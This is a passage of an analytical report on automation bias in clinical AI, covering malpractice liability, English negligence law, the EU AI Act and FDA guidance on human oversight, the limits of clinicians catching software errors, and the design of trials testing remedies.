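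Fear of lawsuits gives cautious radiologists a reason to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. A patient whose radiologist overrides a correct flag may sue and will probably win, while a patient who has an unnecessary scan or biopsy because of a false flag is much less likely to sue. This fear should raise relative AI reliance when the software has found a real disease, but lower relative self-reliance when it has raised a false alarm. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about such "defensive medicine", though Sánchez notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI increases it.

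Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. AZmed reports that only 48.8% of participants sided with the patient with the brain bleed after learning that half of the AI's alerts were false. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and debate the case, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

How the radiologist works with the AI also matters. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, March 2026) describes a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, again about a brain bleed that a radiologist missed and an AI flagged. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the radiologist's legal risk. If double-checking means reading the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, the hospital could record both readings and calculate the reliance rates from them.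 This would take extra time, which could use up much of the time the software saves.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 BMJ opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. These claims and complaints don't establish that software harmed anyone.

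English courts will probably judge such cases by the existing test for negligence, known as Bolam. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, provided their view is logical. A legal statement of July 2026 takes this position, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Under this test, a doctor has a defence if they had good reasons to override a correct suggestion, or if they followed a wrong one that most colleagues would have trusted. As more doctors rely on a program, ignoring it may become harder to defend.

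NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer. The hospital's indemnity then covers the claim, so an individual NHS doctor should face less financial pressure to defer to the software than an American one. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, still warns that clinicians could end up with all the blame for defective software. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* explains that the law doesn't clearly treat AI systems as "products", which makes it harder to hold developers responsible.

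The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. A law that protected only doctors who followed the software would add to over-reliance by giving them another reason to defer to it. Extending the protection to doctors who recorded a sound reason for overriding the software would avoid this.

### EU and US rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. This duty does not yet apply to diagnostic software. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Sánchez gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include most AI-enabled medical devices, and 2 December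 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The original dates were in August 2027 and August 2026, respectively.

The Pakistani trial of trained physicians suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. Sánchez adds that a hospital can meet a requirement for human oversight by having someone countersign a recommendation without examining it. The article would help patients more if regulators expected developers to measure how often users catch a system's mistakes.

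The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses automation bias when it decides which software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One condition is that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, so programs that mark mammograms remain devices. The fourth is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

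The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that the risk grows when clinicians have no time to consider other information. The FDA therefore does not exempt software for urgent decisions. For other software, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the data and methods behind a recommendation, the results of validation studies, and any missing information about the patient.

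*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. Newer evidence partly supports the agency. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants relied more on the program under a ten-second limit, although they made no more wrong decisions because of it.

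According to Cooley, the FDA has also relaxed its 2022 guidance, which required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now says it will not enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives little reason to expect that offering several options will keep clinicians thinking. Their radiologists were more likely to adopt a wrong first suggestion when it came with four alternatives.

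### Whether human oversight can catch the errors

The American and European rules both depend on clinicians being able to recognise a program's mistakes. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls this a "fragile assumption". In one example, a doctor sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and accept the legal risk if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on clinicians to catch errors shifts responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors.

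Even a perfectly independent clinician would miss some of a program's errors. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working alone were right in only 34 of the 120 readings where the program was wrong. Even if wrong predictions had never swayed them, they would have caught fewer than 30% of the program's errors, because most of the slides were hard for humans as well. Training against automation bias would not have helped them catch the rest.

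Oversight still protects some patients. Clinicians, who could check the tracing themselves, rejected most of the electrocardiogram machines' false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Oversight is likely to work best where clinicians can verify a suggestion quickly and would often be right without it. Where they can't, a hospital gains more from testing the program on its own patients and auditing a sample of results than from requiring another sign-off. The same audits would be essential if clinicians and software had separate roles.

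### Trials of remedies in live care

Researchers could compare remedies by giving clinicians the same suggestions and randomising only how the suggestions appear. One group might see only the suggested diagnosis, another might also see the reasons for it, and a third might have to enter their own diagnosis first. To calculate both reliance rates, the researchers would need the first two groups to record a provisional answer in a random share of cases. Keeping the suggestions identical would avoid the problem in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, where the format also changed how often the advice was right.

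Such trials would detect a loss of benefit much sooner than a gain in protection. Detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 65% to 75% would take about 330 cases per group in which the clinician was right at first and the software was wrong. Collecting that many cases would take about 5,000 decisions per group at the error rates in the CORA study, and about 50,000 at those in the lung pathology trial. Detecting an equally large fall in relative AI reliance would take only about 2,500 readings per group in the lung trial, because the program was so often right when a pathologist was wrong. A small trial might therefore show that a remedy makes clinicians reject good advice without showing whether it protects them from bad advice.
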